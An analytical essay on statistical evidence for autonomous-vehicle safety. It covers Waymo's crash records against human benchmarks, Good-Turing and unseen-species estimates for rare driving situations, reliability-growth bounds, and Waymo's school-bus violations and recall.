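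Waymo has had no serious crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta, but only the Los Angeles record is strong evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers. Cars as dangerous as human drivers would have had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of driving 67 million miles there without a serious crash. In Atlanta they would have had a 15% chance, and Waymo would need about 13.6 million miles without a serious crash before the upper bound on its serious-crash rate fell to the human benchmark. The Atlanta evidence is stronger for injury crashes, since Waymo had seven and human drivers would have been expected to have about 56 over the same distance.

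Austin is a borderline case. Waymo uses two-sided intervals with a 2.5% chance of error at each end, which changes the 3 in the rule of three to 3.7. The bound for Austin is then about 0.18, just above the benchmark.

Picking only the cities with no serious crashes favors those where Waymo has been lucky. The combined record, which avoids this problem, has three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles. That gives an upper bound of about 0.029 per million miles, still 87% below the benchmark.

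The perfect record in Los Angeles may already have ended. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) describes a crash there in late July, after the published record ends. Waymo says another car struck a pedestrian, swerved into the opposite lane and hit the robotaxi. If that crash counts as serious, the bound for Los Angeles rises to about 0.07, still less than half the benchmark.

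### Too few miles to judge deaths

Waymo does not compare deaths separately. It says it has not yet driven enough miles to detect a statistically significant difference, and it will use its published benchmarks for fatal crashes once it has.

At RAND's national benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, one would expect about three deaths in 271.3 million miles of human driving. The number of vehicles in fatal crashes would be higher, because one death can involve several vehicles. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, and if fatal crashes do too, one would expect about five vehicles in fatal crashes. The range of three to five is only approximate, because the national rate also includes freeways and rural roads.

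The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars, none of which appeared to be Waymo's fault. Two of them fall within the published record. In the first, which Infobae's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026) dates to January 2025, a human driver in a Tesla caused a pileup in San Francisco that killed a man and damaged an empty Waymo. In the second, later that year, a motorcyclist in Arizona died after hitting a Waymo and landing in the road.

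The third death happened in Dallas in August 2026, after the record ends and outside the five areas. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* reports that, according to the preliminary police investigation, an SUV hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a Waymo robotaxi. Waymo said its car had slowed to about 5 miles per hour.

Driverless cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 12% chance of two or fewer fatal crashes if five were expected, and a 42% chance if three were expected. The count of two is therefore consistent with no improvement, and also with a fatal crash rate less than a tenth of the human one.

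RAND's test would take 711 million miles with a limit of three deaths set in advance. At 6 million miles a week, Waymo could reach that in about another year.

### When injuries predict deaths, and when they don't

A *surrogate event* is a more frequent event, such as an injury crash or a near miss, that analysts count in place of a rarer one. Estimating the rate of a surrogate takes far less driving. But the 95% reduction in serious crashes implies a 95% reduction in deaths only if the remaining crashes are as likely to kill someone as the ones Waymo prevented.

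Suppose human drivers have 90 injury crashes of an ordinary type, each with a 1% chance of killing someone, and 10 of a violent type, each with a 10% chance. The expected number of deaths is 1.9. If a new car prevents 90% of the ordinary crashes and none of the violent ones, injury crashes fall by 81%, from 100 to 19, but expected deaths fall by only 43%, from 1.9 to 1.09. If the car prevented 81% of each type, expected deaths would also fall by 81%.

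Waymo has prevented some types of crash more than others. It had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, against the 404 expected at human rates, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, against 169 expected. Rear-end crashes therefore make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 17% for human drivers.

Other people seem to cause many of the remaining crashes. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that, in the insurance institute's study, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Waymo's car was standing still in 82 of the 186 crashes the company reported in Los Angeles County between January and early October 2026.

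Waymo found a similar difference when it reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided 100% of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

We can also test the prediction against the two deaths. Cutting the expected three to five fatal crashes by 95% would leave 0.15 to 0.26, and the chance of seeing two or more would then be only about 1% to 3%. If Waymo's count of serious crashes includes both deaths, as its definition implies, two of the three were fatal. The estimates above imply that roughly 5% to 9% of human drivers' serious crashes are fatal. Two deaths are too few to settle anything, and surprising patterns are easy to find in a small record after the fact. But the two deaths are a reason not to assume that fatalities have fallen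 as much as serious injuries.

There is also an argument that deaths should fall more than injuries. Waymo points out that its cars don't speed, drink or get distracted, and that it requires passengers to wear seat belts, all of which address major causes of fatal crashes. The argument is persuasive for deaths that a robotaxi would otherwise cause, but less so for deaths that result from somebody else's mistake.

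Very minor crashes are a poor surrogate because human drivers rarely report them, which leaves nothing to compare the driverless record with. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour.

### Old software, new roads and snow

The record combines every version of the software since 2020. Waymo argues that splitting up the miles would weaken the statistics and that most of the miles are recent. It compares its approach with studies of automatic emergency braking that combine several manufacturers' systems. Combining versions is reasonable for estimating how much harm the cars have prevented so far, but someone getting into a robotaxi today needs to know how safe the current version is.

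Subtracting one edition of Waymo's record from the next gives an estimate for the most recent months alone. Waymo had about 155 injury crashes through March 2026 and 183 through June, so about 28 happened in the last three months. Human drivers would have had about 160 over the same distance, so the reduction was about 83%, close to the figure for the whole record. Waymo had no new serious crashes in those months, while human drivers would have had about eight. These estimates assume that Waymo did not revise its older figures much between editions.

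Injury counts can also reveal a bad update fairly quickly. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo has about 11 injury crashes every four weeks. If an update doubled the rate, it would have about 22, which would be hard to explain by chance. A doubling of the death rate could go unnoticed for years.

The record can't show, however, how the cars compare with people in conditions it leaves out, such as snow. Waymo says that none of the five areas gets appreciable snow. It opened its service in Denver on September 1, 2026 (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*), so its first winter there falls outside the record. If the benchmark for injury crashes in snow were the same as in the five areas, about 800,000 snowy miles without an injury crash would be enough to show that the cars are no worse than people. Showing the same for deaths would still take hundreds of millions of snowy miles. Waymo can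 also pause its service in a storm, as FutureSearch reports it did in the Bay Area in November. This protects passengers, but the cars gain less experience of the worst weather.

The comparison also leaves out freeways, because Waymo had driven too few miles on them. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that three of the cars had driven into a construction zone and that another incident the next day involved highway patrol vehicles. The department called the operations an imminent hazard, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market.

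According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, Waymo's recall filing lists eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. None caused a collision or an injury, so crash statistics would not have revealed the problem. The department acted on the near misses before any construction worker was hurt.

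## How slowly experience uncovers new kinds of situation

Waymo's crash record covers 271 million miles, but it doesn't directly show the *unseen share*, the probability that the next situation is of a kind the cars have never met. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass. The record contains no examples of these kinds, but their total probability can still be estimated. Alan Turing found a way to do this during the Second World War while working on the Enigma cipher, as *The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2011) recounts. His colleague I. J. Good published the method in 1953.

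### The Good-Turing estimate

The estimate is the number of kinds met exactly once, divided by the total number of encounters. Suppose a robotaxi company logs every time one of its cars stops and calls a remote operator. After 40 calls, the log might look like this.

| Reason for the call | Number of calls |
|---|---|
| Double-parked truck | 14 |
| Construction cones | 9 |
| Person directing traffic | 5 |
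| Ambulance approaching from behind | 3 |
| Fallen branch | 2 |
| Flooded road | 2 |
| Mattress, loose horse, film crew, street parade, stuck railroad gate | 1 each |

The log of 40 calls contains 11 different reasons, five of which appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next call is for a reason the company has never seen is therefore 5/40, or 12.5%. If the cars drove 200,000 miles to produce these calls, the company should at first expect a new reason about once every 40,000 miles.

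This works because any call in the log can be treated as if it came after the other 39. It would then have been new to the company only if its kind appears nowhere else in the log, which is true of five of the 40 calls.

A kind with frequency p turns up exactly once in n encounters with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by n gives the average share of encounters whose kind turns up only once. This equals the sum of p(1 − p)^(n−1), which is also the average unseen share after n − 1 encounters. One more encounter hardly changes the unseen share when n is large. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which uses the estimate to analyze false statements by language models, includes a lemma that the two averages are very close for any distribution.

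*Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) points out that the derivation does not depend on how the frequencies fall from common kinds to rare ones. It does require the encounters to be independent and to all come from the same list. Small logs also give rough estimates. By chance, the log could easily have had three or eight single calls instead of five, so the true share might be anywhere from about 8% to 20%.

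The estimate is less reliable when the tail is short. On a geometric list where each kind is half as common as the one before, the average number of kinds met exactly once stays at about 1.4, however long the log grows. In about one log in five, no kind appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero even though the true unseen share is not. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) shows that no other method can fix this, because none can guarantee a small percentage error for every possible list. The estimate works for power-law lists, and *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) finds that it approaches the true share as fast as any method can.

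### How the unseen share falls

The Good-Turing estimate describes an existing log. Predicting how many new kinds much more experience would uncover requires an assumption about how frequency falls with rank. On a power-law list, the k-th most common kind has frequency C/k^a, where the constant C makes the frequencies add up to 1. After n encounters, that kind has turned up nC/k^a times on average. This number equals 1 at rank k = (Cn)^(1/a). The learner has probably met the kinds more common than the one at this rank and missed most of the rarer ones, so the number of distinct kinds met grows as n^(1/a).

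The unseen share is the slope of the same curve of kinds met against encounters, because an encounter with a 5% chance of being new adds 0.05 kinds on average. The slope of n^(1/a) is proportional to n^(1/a − 1), so the unseen share falls as n^−(1 − 1/a).

For the constant, add up C/k^a × exp(−nC/k^a), the frequency of each kind times the chance of having missed it. Replacing the sum by an integral gives

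unseen share ≈ Γ(1 − 1/a) × C^(1/a) / a × n^−(1 − 1/a)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For a = 2, this comes to 0.69/√n, and the number of kinds met is 1.38√n. A learner has met about 14 kinds after 100 encounters, with an unseen share of 6.9%. After 10,000 encounters it has met about 138 kinds, and the unseen share is 0.69%.

| Frequencies | Unseen share after a million encounters | 100 times more experience divides it by | Experience needed for a tenfold reduction |
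|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, halving each time | 0.00014% | about 100 | 10 times as much |
| Power law, a = 2 | 0.07% | 10 | 100 times |
| Power law, a = 1.5 | 0.9% | 4.6 | 1,000 times |
| Power law, a = 1.25 | 7% | 2.5 | 100,000 times |
| Power law, a = 1.1 | 32% | 1.5 | 100 billion times |

Waymo needed nearly six years to drive its first 271 million rider-only miles. A tenfold reduction at a = 1.5 requires a thousand times that distance, about what all Americans together drive in a month. At a = 1.25, the exponent in Mobileye's example, the same reduction requires a hundred thousand times that distance, which would take them more than eight years. Mobileye concludes that scaling up data is useful but too slow when the target is an extremely low error rate on rare scenarios. It had a commercial interest in this conclusion, because it was presenting its own tool for finding failures, but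 the arithmetic holds if the exponent is correct.

Andrej Karpathy, who spent five years on self-driving, has said that each additional "nine" of reliability, such as the step from 99% to 99.9%, takes a constant amount of work. If work is measured in miles driven, no row of the table fits this. Even on the geometric list, each additional nine requires nine times as many miles as all the driving before it.

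The remark about constant work per nine fits the geometric list if work means the number of kinds engineers have to handle. When each kind is half as frequent as the one before, handling three or four more kinds is enough for another nine. With a = 2, however, each nine requires handling ten times as many kinds as before, and with a = 1.5, a hundred times as many. The work per nine could then stay constant only if each repair covered more kinds than the last. Repairing kinds one at a time runs into what Koopman calls a ceiling.

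Karpathy also recalls a perfect demonstration ride around Palo Alto in about 2014. A single ride consists almost entirely of common kinds of situation, so it could be perfect whichever exponent in the table applied.

### How far ahead anyone can forecast

The growth laws assume that the power law continues into the unseen part of the list. Statisticians have also studied how much they can predict without this assumption, starting with a problem about butterflies.

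In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet returned from two years of trapping in Malaya. He had caught 118 species exactly once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, reproduce an account of how he asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would yield. Fisher's answer, which Good and Toulmin improved in 1956, was to add and subtract the counts in turn:

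118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … − 12 + 6 = 75

The alternating signs come from the Poisson model. Suppose a two-year trapping trip catches a species x times on average. The chance of missing it on the first trip and catching it on a second trip of equal length is exp(−x) × (1 − exp(−x)). The second factor can be written as the series x − x²/2! + x³/3! − …, and exp(−x) × x^i/i! is the chance of catching the species exactly i times on the first trip. Summing over all species turns each term into the number of species caught exactly i times, which Corbet already had. For the robotaxi company's log, the same sum predicts five new reasons in the next 40 calls.

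If the second trip is t times as long as the first, the i-th count must be multiplied by t^i. This causes no problem when the second trip is shorter than the first, but when it is longer, the last terms dominate the total. With t = 2, the first 14 terms of Corbet's table add up to minus 188,220 species, and adding the fifteenth changes the total to 8,388.

Efron and Thisted proposed a remedy in 1976, when they estimated how many words Shakespeare knew. They multiplied the later terms by weights that shrink toward zero. The method worked well in practice, but for decades nobody could prove how accurate it was when the second sample was larger than the first.

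Orlitsky and colleagues proved that, with suitable weights, n encounters support a forecast over a further t × n encounters as long as t is at most proportional to the logarithm of n. They also proved that no method can forecast further for every distribution, apart from constant factors. Ignoring those factors, their bound on the typical error is n^(−1/(2t)), measured as a fraction of the largest possible number of new kinds. For a million encounters this is about 3% at t = 2 but 61% at t = 14, which is worse than guessing half the maximum, since that guess is never off by more than 50%.

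The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 7 and that of a million is about 14, so a thousand times more data only doubles the range of the forecast. Even at a = 2, reducing the unseen share to a tenth takes 100 times more experience. A company with a million encounters therefore cannot predict how many new kinds it will meet while gathering that much experience, unless it assumes something about the tail.

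The usual assumption is a power law. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, then forecasts the number of new kinds as

S × ((1 + t)^α − 1)

where S is the number of kinds met so far and α is the fraction of them met exactly once. In the notation used here α is 1/a, because the growth laws imply that a learner has met 1/a of its known kinds only once. Corbet had already noticed that this fraction seemed to stay constant as his collection grew. In the company's log, α is 5/11, which corresponds to a = 2.2. The formula predicts about 20 new reasons by the time the log is ten times as long and 78 by the time it is a hundred times as long. Eleven kinds are far too few to pin down the exponent, so the second forecast could be badly wrong.

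None of these methods estimates how many kinds exist in total. Eriksson distinguishes how much one *could* discover from how much one *will* discover, giving the example of the bugs that exist in software and those that users will encounter in a given period. The total depends on kinds too rare to appear in the data. Orlitsky and colleagues note that statistical models for estimating the total have to assume a known minimum frequency for every kind.

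Dependence between encounters can also ruin a forecast. In Eriksson's extreme case, one cave contains all the animals, so an expedition finds either every species or none. Snow similarly brings buried lane markings, spinning cars and snowplows at the same time, and a fleet that has never driven in snow has none of them in its log. The Good-Turing estimate from that log could be very low and still be no guide to the company's first winter in Denver. For milder cases, Eriksson treats whole days, instead of single specimens, as independent. For cars, the unit could be a trip or a day in one city.

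### What driving data show

A straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes is the traditional sign of a power law, but several other distributions also look nearly straight there. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman proposed a stricter procedure in 2009. First, the analyst chooses the point above which the law might hold, fits the exponent and measures the largest gap between the data and the fitted curve. The analyst then generates many artificial data sets from the fitted law and measures the same gap in each. If fewer than about 10% of them fit as badly as the real data, the analyst rejects the law. Finally, the analyst checks whether another distribution, such as the lognormal, fits better. Moreno-Sánchez and colleagues found that even word frequencies often fail tests of this kind.

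Applying such a test to driving would require defining the kinds of situation in advance and counting every encounter with each kind, including those that went smoothly. Most published driving data do not include these counts.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, studied how abruptly cars speed up, slow down and swerve. They used a neural network to predict each car's next acceleration and the uncertainty of that prediction, then measured how far the actual acceleration differed from the predicted one. On average, differences of more than five standard deviations were about 70,000 times as common as a bell curve implied. A modified power law predicted their frequency to within about 12% on average.

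This is good evidence that extreme maneuvers are much more common than a bell curve suggests. But it concerns the size of one quantity, while the growth laws describe how the number of different kinds grows. A hundred drivers who brake very hard may all do so for the same reason. The fitted tails also differ widely between data sets. In one, the chance of exceeding a given size falls roughly as the size to the power of −1.2, while at one American intersection the fitted curve is almost exponential.

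Other data sets begin with a selection. Motional, a self-driving company, picked 20,000 "long-tail" clips from 10,000 hours of human driving. The clips total 105 hours, or about 1% of the driving, but this percentage depends on how many clips Motional chose. Voxel51's *The Long Tail of Autonomous Driving* describes SearchAD, a data set of rare objects in road scenes. It has 90 rare categories and more than 513,000 annotations. Its creators assembled it from 11 collections, and the rarest categories appear in only one or two of them, so a developer using a single collection would miss some categories completely. But a fixed set of 90 categories cannot show how many others exist.

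The power law is an assumption when applied to the kinds of situation themselves. Koopman writes that edge cases "are expected to be" heavy-tailed, and Mobileye's *Why learning from data gets harder in the tail* also treats heavy-tailed scenarios as a known property of driving when it applies its theoretical limit on learning. Both may be right, and a company with a log of calls to remote operators could check by computing the Good-Turing estimate of the share of calls that involve unseen kinds of situation, first after 10,000 calls and again after a million. If that share had fallen by a factor of 100, the tail would be harmless, but if it had fallen by a factor of 2, more driving would be close to useless for finding the remaining kinds.

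Mortgage lending shows that a long tail can matter even when it isn't a power law. *Value of the Long Tail* describes a startup that tried to automate mortgage approvals. About 90% of the conditions for approval, weighted by how often they came up, were fairly easy to automate. But most loans had some oddity, such as income from alimony, an unfinished roof repair or a former spouse on the title, and needed a person. No single oddity was very common. If there were just 50 independent oddities and each affected 2% of loans, 64% of loans would have at least one. A lender could learn all 50 fairly quickly, because each would turn up in one loan out of 50, but learning their combinations would take much longer.

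### Combinations of ordinary features

Ordinary features can combine into new situations, so the number of corner cases can be enormous. Thirty features that are each present or absent, such as rain, darkness, a cyclist or a missing lane marking, can combine in over a billion (2^30) ways. If all the combinations were equally likely, a driver who had met a million situations would still find that 99.9% of later situations were combinations they had never seen.

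But a large number of corners doesn't by itself make a heavy tail. Suppose the 30 features are independent and each is present only 1% of the time. Then 74% of situations have none of them, 22% have one and 3.3% have two. The 466 combinations with at most two features cover 99.7% of exposure, and the remaining billion or so cover the other 0.3%. Most corners are so unlikely that no driver will ever meet them.

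In this example, the unseen share still falls slowly, from 1.9% after 10,000 situations to 0.17% after a million, so 100 times more experience reduces it only about 11-fold. A power law with an exponent near 2 would give almost the same reduction over this range. An engineer who saw only these two figures could easily extrapolate a power law, which the combinations don't follow.

A combination of features counts as a separate kind of situation only if it requires a new response. A driver who slows down for rain and leaves extra room for a cyclist needs to learn nothing new for rain with a cyclist. If every combination were like this, 30 lessons would be enough for all billion. A flooded dip at night is different, because darkness hides the water, and a driver who has learned about floods by day may not notice it in time. The argument from combinations is strongest when features interact like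 this. The number of combinations that do so has to be measured in real traffic, and a billion is only the upper limit.

The same difficulty affects any estimate of the unseen share. If an engineer at the robotaxi company classes a mattress and a fallen branch as objects in the road, and film crews and parades as street closures, only the horse and the railroad gate remain as classes seen once, and the Good-Turing estimate falls from 12.5% to 5%. If another engineer sorted the double-parked trucks by color and license plate, nearly every truck would be its own class and the estimate would rise to nearly half. The cars' abilities would be the same in both cases. An unseen share is therefore meaningful only with the list of classes used to calculate it, and a company that redraws its classes after looking at the log can get almost any estimate it wants.

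Defining a kind as a class of situations that call for the same response limits this freedom, but it also makes the length of the tail depend on the learner. *Some statistical problems with AI* (2022) quotes Filip Piekniewski, who argued that corner cases may all be different but come from common mechanisms, and that a system that understood the mechanisms could deal with the details of each case. A driver who understands that objects fall off trucks does not need separate experience of mattresses, ladders and refrigerators, and so has fewer kinds to learn. Piekniewski thought AI systems were barely beginning to learn mechanisms this way, although he was writing about the systems of several years ago.

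The list of kinds may also be finite. If frequencies follow a power law with a = 2 but there are only 1,000 kinds, the unseen share after 10,000 encounters would be 0.63%, compared with 0.69% for an endless list, so the learner could hardly detect the cutoff from the log. After 10 million encounters, the unseen share would be about 2,000 times lower than for the endless list, because the learner would have met nearly every kind.

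A known cutoff on the number of kinds limits the average unseen share. After n encounters, no kind can add more than about 0.37/n to that average, since common kinds have almost certainly turned up and rare ones contribute little. With 1,000 kinds and a million encounters, the average unseen share is at most 0.037%, whatever the frequencies are. Berend and Kontorovich derive tight bounds of this type. Nobody can justify the number 1,000 from the log alone, but an engineer could argue for it from the design of the system, for example if a warehouse robot works in a closed building where the company controls what enters.

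### When new kinds keep appearing

New kinds of situation keep appearing on public roads. Shared electric scooters hardly existed in American cities when RAND published its estimate in 2016, but within a few years they were common on sidewalks. Cities change their signs, carmakers change the shape of their headlights, and once robotaxis are common, some pedestrians will step in front of them, expecting them to stop. Forecasting methods like those of Orlitsky and colleagues cannot predict such changes because they assume that old and new samples come from the same distribution.

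In a simple model, every kind disappears at some random time and a new kind with the same frequency replaces it. Let N be the number of encounters the learner has during the average lifetime of a kind. At any moment, a kind with frequency p is unknown to the learner with probability 1/(1 + Np). Summing p/(1 + Np) over a power-law list with a = 2 gives an unseen share of about 1.22/√N, however long the learner has been at work.

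If kinds of situation last five years on average and a fleet has a million encounters a year, N is 5 million and the unseen share levels off at about 0.055%. Another decade at the same pace would not reduce it. Halving it would take four times as many encounters per year, which a larger fleet could provide.

The Good-Turing estimate becomes too optimistic in this situation. It counts an encounter as unfamiliar only if its kind appears nowhere else in the log, earlier or later. The first scooter a company's cars met was new at the time, but it stops counting as soon as they meet a second. These errors even out in a stable world, because unseen kinds become rarer as the log grows, but not in the model above, where the estimate from the whole log is only half the true share of unfamiliar encounters.

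Counting how many recent encounters were new when they happened avoids the problem. If ten of the 400 calls in the company's latest month were the first of their kind, its current unseen share is about 2.5%, even if an estimate from the full log is much lower.

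## What it takes to learn from a rare case once it has been met

Once a robotaxi company's cars meet their first loose horse, loose horses no longer count as an unseen kind of case. But the cars have seen only one horse, on one road and in one light, and it may have stayed on the shoulder the whole time. If one example isn't enough to learn the right response, the unseen share understates how much the cars have left to learn.

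### How many examples each kind needs

By the rule of three, a learner has a 95% chance of meeting a kind of case with frequency p at least once in 3/p encounters. The same calculation gives 15.7/p encounters for meeting it at least ten times. If loose horses turn up once per 10 million miles, a fleet has to drive 30 million miles to be 95% sure of meeting one, and 157 million to be as sure of meeting ten. At 6 million miles a week, the first distance takes five weeks and the second takes six months.

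For a single kind, ten examples cost only about five times as much driving as one, because the long and short waits between horses partly even out. For a whole list of kinds the cost is higher. Suppose a learner masters a kind only after m encounters with it. The share of exposure it has not mastered is the sum, over all kinds, of each kind's frequency times the chance of having met it fewer than m times. On a power-law list, this is larger than the unseen share by a factor of

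Γ(m + 1 − 1/a) / (Γ(m) × Γ(2 − 1/a))

With a = 2 and m = 10, the factor is 3.5. After 10,000 encounters, such a learner has an unseen share of 0.69% but can't handle 2.4% of what it meets. Both shares fall as 1/√n, so reducing 2.4% to 0.69% takes about 12 (3.5²) times as many encounters.

The tail exponent hardly changes this multiplier. With a = 1.25, a learner that needs ten examples of each kind instead of one needs about 15 times the data. A learner that needs a thousand needs roughly 1,300 to 1,500 times the data at either exponent. With a = 1.25, however, the data needed for even one example of each kind was already out of reach.

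### Fixing one failure at a time

A company can drive its self-driving cars until something goes wrong, fix the problem and resume driving. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* calls this the drive/fail/fix process and argues that it may never make the cars acceptably safe if surprises on the road are heavy-tailed.

Koopman's second fleet shows how slow the process can be. In its first billion miles, which Koopman equates to about 25 round trips on every road in the world, the fleet met only 1% of the 100,000 kinds of surprise. Each kind occurs once per 100 billion miles, so the fleet would have to drive 69 billion miles (100 billion × ln 2) to meet half of them and halve the rate of surprises. At 6 million miles a week, that would take more than 200 years. Koopman's "ceiling" therefore means very slow improvement, not an absolute limit.

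In *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash*, Squair (2018) reports Koopman's point that very rare events start to appear once a company puts many more vehicles on the road. If such an event happens once per million miles, a company that drives a million miles a year has one to explain each year. If the company grows to 6 million miles a week, it has six to explain each week, although its cars are no worse than before.

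Software engineers had evidence of very rare faults long before this. Edward Adams analyzed faults that customers reported in IBM software from 1975 through 1980. According to Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, a third of the reports concerned faults expected to cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of operation. IBM could learn of such faults because many customers ran the same programs. Adams could also calculate failure rates because IBM recorded how much customers used its machines. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, explains that most fault data include no measure of usage, but IBM needed one to charge customers for machine time.

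Ladkin's conclusion that testing can find only the faults behind about two-thirds of failures probably overstates the problem. Littlewood and Strigini describe the remaining third as a third of the *faults*, not of the failures, and each rare fault causes few failures. A hundred faults that each appear once in 5,000 years together produce one failure every 50 years, while a single fault that appears once a year produces 50 failures in that time. Adams found that most of the benefit of repairing faults in advance came from a fairly small number of frequent ones, which users met early.

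His data therefore show that a program can contain a great many very rare faults, but not that these faults cause a large share of its failures. In Koopman's second fleet, rare faults cause all the failures. Whether driving is more like that fleet or his programs depends on how many rare kinds of failure there are, and we can learn little from a record of failures about the kinds that have not yet occurred.

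### A bound on the faults that remain

If we can estimate how many faults a program started with, a simple argument gives an upper limit on how often it can still fail. Bishop and Bloomfield made this argument in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996), assuming that engineers correctly repair every fault the first time it causes a failure, that repairs do not affect other faults, and that people keep using the program in the same way.

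A fault that causes failures at a rate λ has a chance exp(−λT) of staying hidden through an exposure T. Its average contribution to the failure rate afterward is therefore

λ × exp(−λT)

Frequent faults contribute little, because engineers have almost certainly found them. Extremely rare ones also contribute little, because they hardly ever cause a failure. To find the worst case, differentiate with respect to λ, which gives exp(−λT) × (1 − λT). This is zero when λ = 1/T, and the contribution is then 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. With N faults at the start, the average failure rate after exposure T is at most

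N / (eT)

Ladkin reports that a team doing well delivers about one defect per 4,000 lines of code. A program of 100,000 lines would then start with 25 faults. After 10,000 hours of use and repair, it should fail no more than about once per 1,090 hours on average. By the same calculation, it would take about 9 billion hours of use to guarantee the aviation target of one failure per billion hours.

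The formula can also be used to estimate the number of faults. In the command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, engineers had seen 130 failures after running the program for about 70 times its average time between failures, so the failure rate times the exposure was about 70. Since the bound limits this product to N/e, the program must have started with at least 190 faults if the assumptions held, and at least 60 remained. The estimate is rough because the bound applies to averages, and a single program can deviate from it.

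Bishop and Bloomfield compared their bound with several sets of data. In one experiment, three versions of a program contained 31 known faults between them. Most of the observed times between failures were longer than the bound, and the one that fell far short came from a faulty repair. Telephone switches sometimes did more than ten times better than the bound, but their record worsened when customers installed new switches, probably because the new sites used the software differently.

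These comparisons are encouraging, but they favor the theory because Bishop and Bloomfield chose N in hindsight. They set N to the number of known faults for the experiment, and to 50% more than the known number for the telephone switches. They estimated that the bound is usually too pessimistic by less than a factor of ten. They later derived a less pessimistic version in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* by assuming that fault rates follow a log-normal distribution.

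The bound is much less useful for a self-driving car, because the car's behavior comes largely from training and nobody can estimate the number of faults in a neural network from its lines of code. For an endless power-law list, N is infinite, so there is no bound. Bishop and Bloomfield note that a program with infinitely many infinitely small faults would never improve, however long engineers tested and repaired it. Koopman's second fleet is close to this. With 100,000 faults and a billion miles, the bound is one surprise per 27,000 miles, but the fleet does far better than that even before any repairs.

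The bound also depends on the assumption that one failure is enough for engineers to correct a fault. For faults that take d failures to correct, Bishop and Bloomfield obtain a bound of Nd/(eT), which is exact if each failure has a one-in-d chance of leading to a repair. If a learner needs exactly ten examples of each fault, the Poisson formula gives a worst case of about 5.8N/T, 16 times the bound for a learner that needs only one.

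### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's cars had many opportunities to learn about school buses. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed one driving around a stopped school bus (Michigan Public, 2025). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, opened an investigation in October. Waymo had passed 100 million miles and was adding about two million a week, and partly on that basis NHTSA (2025) judged that "the likelihood of other prior similar incidents is high".

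School districts found more incidents. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), Austin documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools recorded six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

Waymo told the Austin school district in a letter on November 5, 2025, that it had updated its software to stop its cars from illegally passing school buses. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* describes a November 20 memo in which the district counted five violations since that letter and demanded that the cars stay off the road during school bus hours. In December, Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles, all of which had already received the update. The incidents continued, and *The Waymo School Bus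 Problem* (Koopman, 2026) lists one on January 12, 2026.

A remote worker's mistake also contributed to the January incident. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car stopped for the bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus's signals were active. The worker answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The board has not yet determined the probable cause, but more training in recognizing school buses would not by itself prevent a remote worker's mistake.

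The Austin district also tried to help Waymo train the cars to stop for its buses, but Wired reported in March 2026 that this hadn't worked. Koopman speculates that end-to-end learning is responsible. In such a system, one large network learns to turn sensor data directly into driving, so engineers have no separate school bus rule to correct. They have to work out which training examples would change the behavior, which can be difficult once the network has learned the wrong one.

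Waymo's own account suggests another explanation. The defect description in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) mentions features that Waymo designed to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles. Cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while its lights were still flashing. If learning to make way for some vehicles interfered with learning to wait for others, the cars could have failed even after seeing thousands of school buses.

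In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. The agency said most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo declared the repair complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026".

Some evidence supports the reply. Austin alone recorded more than one violation a week in autumn 2025. From April to early November 2026 there were about 20 school weeks, and by the rule of three, 20 weeks without a citation imply a rate of at most about one citation every seven weeks. The rate of violations may be higher, because a citation requires somebody to notice the violation and issue a ticket. Even if the problem is now solved, solving it took at least 25 recorded failures, and with d = 25 Bishop and Bloomfield's bound is 25 times weaker.

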